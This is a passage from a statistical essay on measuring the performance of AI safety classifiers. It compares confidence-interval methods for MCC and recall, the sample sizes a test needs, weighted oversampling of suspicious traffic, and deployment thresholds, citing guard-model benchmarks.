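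Other evaluation choices can affect the decision more than the interval does. The largest Qwen3Guard model has an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English prompt benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best rival. For each benchmark, the average uses the better of two results, one that counts "controversial" as unsafe and one that counts it as safe. Using the same rule for all seven benchmarks would have given an average of 86.2 or 86.3, depending on the rule, and both are below the rival's.

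### A deployment rule for the running example

Suppose a team will deploy the classifier in the running example only if the lower limit for its harmful-class MCC exceeds a fixed bar.

| Bar | Textbook Fisher (lower limit 0.625) | Plain delta (0.455) | Fisher's z (0.379) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Deploy | Reject | Reject |
| 0.40 | Deploy | Deploy | Reject |
| 0.35 | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy |

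With a bar of 0.60, the team would deploy the classifier because its software used the wrong variance. If the true MCC and the bar were both 0.690, the textbook lower limit would exceed the bar in about 31 percent of large samples instead of the intended 2.5 percent.

The plain and Fisher's z intervals lead to different decisions only if the passing score is between 0.379 and 0.455, as 0.40 is. The percentile bootstrap and Bayesian intervals from the earlier comparison have lower limits of about 0.40 and 0.41, which are too close to 0.40 to give a clear decision either. A team should choose its method before it sees the results, because otherwise it can pick whichever interval passes.

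### Why one-sided coverage matters

Rejecting a good classifier has drawbacks, but approving a bad one lets harmful material through, so the team needs to know how often the lower limit exceeds the true score.

The published simulations of MCC intervals give only two-sided coverage. If an interval has 92 percent coverage, its lower limit could exceed the true score in 0 to 8 percent of samples, compared with a target of 2.5 percent. The misses can be split very unevenly between the two sides of the interval, as they were for the pooled MCC.

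*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* distinguishes intervals that lie above the true value from those that lie below it, for simple proportions such as recall. Anglin finds that when a percentile bootstrap interval misses the true value, it usually lies too high, particularly with fewer than 50 relevant items or a true value above 0.8. Adding one success and one failure before resampling makes misses in the two directions about equally common in most settings. Adding two of each overcorrects, so more of the intervals lie too low.

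A team that cares only about the lower limit can choose a one-sided interval. Bowyer and colleagues explain that confidence intervals correspond to significance tests, and that with suitable changes this also holds for one-sided tests. To keep the risk of setting the lower limit too high at 5 percent, the evaluator subtracts 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. In the running example, this raises the plain lower limit to 0.492 and the Fisher's z limit to 0.439, so both are now above the bar of 0.40. The decision can therefore depend on the accepted level of risk as well as on the method.

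For recall, we can calculate the risk of a wrong approval exactly. In the next table, the true recall is 0.90, and the team deploys the filter if a one-sided 95 percent lower limit exceeds 0.90. If the limit has its stated coverage, the team will deploy the filter at most 5 percent of the time.

| Harmful items | Plain interval | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 0% | 0% |
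| 50 | 11.2% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 11.7% | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| 300 | 7.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% |

When a test contains ten harmful items, the filter catches all of them 35 percent of the time. The plain interval then shrinks to the single point 1, so the team deploys the filter. The other two methods never approve it, because a perfect result on ten items is too little evidence that recall is above 0.90. At 50 and 100 items, the plain interval still produces more than twice the intended number of wrong approvals. Undercoverage can therefore change decisions at sample sizes common in safety testing.

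Undercoverage matters much less for large samples. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its safeguards raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random conversations, equivalent to 19 conversations. If we treat this increase as a simple proportion, the plain interval is 0.21 to 0.55 percent and the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.23 to 0.59 percent, a difference that would change few teams' decisions.

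### What a summary score can hide

The team might not be able to answer its question even with an MCC interval that has perfect coverage. These three classifiers, each tested on 10 harmful and 290 harmless answers, have almost the same MCC.

| Harmful answers caught | False alarms | MCC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 7 of 10 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 10 of 10 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

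A minimum MCC can't specify how many false alarms a team will accept to catch every harmful answer. Ten in 300 may be acceptable if people review every flagged answer, but the team may want fewer if the system blocks flagged answers automatically.

It also gives little information about how many harmful answers get through. The classifier in the running example (middle row) has a Clopper-Pearson interval for recall of 0.35 to 0.93, so it could be missing anywhere from 7 to 65 percent of harmful answers.

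*Iris Content Guard* reports nearly equal F1 scores on requests for two models, 88.8 percent for Iris and 88.5 percent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger general-purpose model. When each may flag at most 5 percent of safe requests, Iris catches 78.6 percent of the harmful ones and DeepSeek only 46.6 percent. At a limit of 10 percent, the gap almost disappears, with 88.6 percent for Iris and 87.3 percent for DeepSeek. Ovalle and colleagues explain that the scores of reasoning models cluster near 0 and 1, so a slightly stricter limit can force the threshold up enough to discard many true violations. With 1,479 harmful requests, the recalls at the 5 percent limit have margins of error between 2 and 3 percentage points, so the choice of false-positive limit matters far more here than sampling error.

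Overall recall can hide differences between sources of harmful items. One version of the *SALLIE* detector catches 71 percent of visual attacks overall, but nearly all of those from one benchmark and none of the 140 from another. The same version has a false-positive rate of 6 percent on test texts, although the researchers set its threshold to keep the rate below 0.1 percent on validation data. Those data included more than 15,000 harmless examples, text and images together, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. The test texts probably differ from the validation texts.

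### How many harmful items does a test need?

For recall, the relevant sample size is the number of harmful items. Anglin calculates how many a test needs for a 95 percent Agresti-Coull interval of a given precision:

| True recall | Within ±0.10 | Within ±0.05 | Within ±0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 61 | 245 | 983 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 0.95 | 31 | 93 | 314 |

At a prevalence of 1 percent, a random sample would need about 4,000 items to include 40 harmful ones and 14,500 to include 145.

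*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) studies guard classifiers on data in which 3.7 percent of items are harmful. It selects the training method with the highest recall on a validation set and treats recalls within 0.02 of each other as tied. A recall of 0.90 has a standard error of 0.02 when measured on 225 harmful items, and at 3.7 percent prevalence a validation set would need about 6,100 items to include that many. With a smaller set, chance could easily produce gaps larger than the tie margin.

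A team that only wants to show that recall exceeds some minimum can plan for a test without misses. If the true recall is r, the probability of catching all m harmful items is rᵐ. The team needs this to be at most 5 percent when r equals the minimum, so

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(r)

For a minimum of 0.90 this gives 28.4, which rounds up to 29 items. The next table converts the results to random sample sizes at 1 percent prevalence. The last column is larger because the number of harmful items in a random sample varies, so a sample just large enough to contain the required number on average will contain too few about half the time.

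| Recall to show | Harmful items, all caught | Average random sample | Random sample with a 95% chance of enough harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | 29 | 2,900 | 3,800 |
| Above 0.95 | 59 | 5,900 | 7,200 |
| Above 0.99 | 299 | 29,900 | 32,800 |

*CourtGuard* (2026) reports recall and a version of F1 that gives recall more weight, and its test sets have 50, 150 and 180 items. The items in the set of 50 are all attacks. Even a perfect result on that set would show only that recall on such attacks is above 0.94.

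A test that allows no misses can be small, but many good filters will fail it. A filter with a true recall of 0.95 has only a 23 percent chance of catching all 29 harmful items, so the team would usually fail to show that its recall is above 0.90. If the test uses 180 harmful items and allows up to 11 misses, that filter's chance of passing rises to about 80 percent, while the risk of approving a filter with a recall of 0.90 stays below 5 percent.

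### Oversampling suspicious traffic

Labelling 30,000 conversations to find 299 harmful ones is expensive. A team can reduce the cost by labelling a larger share of the suspicious conversations and correcting for this afterwards:

1. Run a cheap screening model on all traffic and split it into a suspicious group and a remainder.
2. Draw a random sample from each group and have people label both samples.
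3. Give each labelled item a weight equal to the size of its group divided by the size of the sample from that group.
4. Divide the total weight of the harmful items that the classifier caught by the total weight of all harmful items. The result estimates recall in real traffic.

Suppose 100,000 conversations include 1,000 harmful ones, and the screening model puts 5,500 conversations in the suspicious group, including 900 of the harmful ones. The team labels 1,000 conversations from each group, so the weights are 5.5 for the suspicious group and 94.5 for the remainder. It can expect to find about 164 harmful conversations in the suspicious sample and about one in the other. If the classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful conversations in the suspicious group and 20 percent of those in the remainder, its true recall is 0.875. Without weights, the estimate would be about 0.945, because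 harmful conversations from the remainder are underrepresented in the sample.

The weights remove this bias but make the estimate very sensitive to harmful items in the remainder, each of which counts as much as 17 from the suspicious group. The next table compares the design with a simple random sample of 2,000. Its second row assumes a better screening model that puts 990 of the 1,000 harmful conversations in the suspicious group.

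| Harmful conversations in the suspicious group | True recall | Standard error, random sample | Standard error, oversampling with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.875 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| 99% | 0.943 | 0.052 | 0.031 |

Oversampling is slightly worse than random sampling with the weaker screening model, but with the better one it is as precise as a random sample almost three times as large.

Those standard errors are rough, and the precision in the second row can be misleading. About 90 percent of the time, the sample from the remainder would contain no harmful items. The estimated recall would then be about 0.95, which ignores any harmful conversations the screening model missed. But finding zero harmful items out of 1,000 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.3 percent, or about 283 undetected harmful conversations in the remainder. If the classifier missed all of these, its recall would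 be only 0.74. Labelling 10,000 conversations from the remainder and again finding none harmful would raise this worst case to 0.92.

The team also needs a screening model that is independent of the classifier under test. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a first stage passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a stronger classifier and lets the rest through. It would be convenient to divide the sample the same way, but the team would then sample most thinly from the traffic that the first stage let through, which contains every harmful exchange it missed.

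### One summary score or separate rates?

Yang and colleagues favour MCC as a single score for ranking methods because it penalizes a tool that flags nearly everything. One setting of a competing scanner does slightly worse than chance, with an MCC of −0.037, but its F1 of 0.157 makes it look poor but still of some use. A single score is also convenient during development, when a team may compare hundreds of versions, and it gives the team less room to emphasize whichever error rate looks best.

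Separate rates would also have exposed the problem with this scanner, which flags 82 percent of malicious files and 86 percent of harmless ones. They also let a team set a different requirement for each type of mistake. *SkillGate* treats recall as its main operational measure because missing a malicious file is worse than blocking a harmless one. *BanglaShield* reports the share of unsafe prompts that its classifier labels completely safe separately from the share whose severity it only underestimates.

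For a deployment decision, the case for separate rates seems stronger. If a filter must pass both a recall test and a false-positive test, the team needs no correction for testing twice. A filter whose true recall is too low has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the recall test, so its chance of passing both is no higher.

A good filter is more likely to be rejected as the number of requirements grows. A filter with an 80 percent chance of passing in each of 14 harm categories has only a 4 percent chance of passing in all of them, if the results are independent. A team could set separate passing thresholds for the few categories in which a miss would do the most damage and pool the rest, as long as it chooses the grouping before the test.
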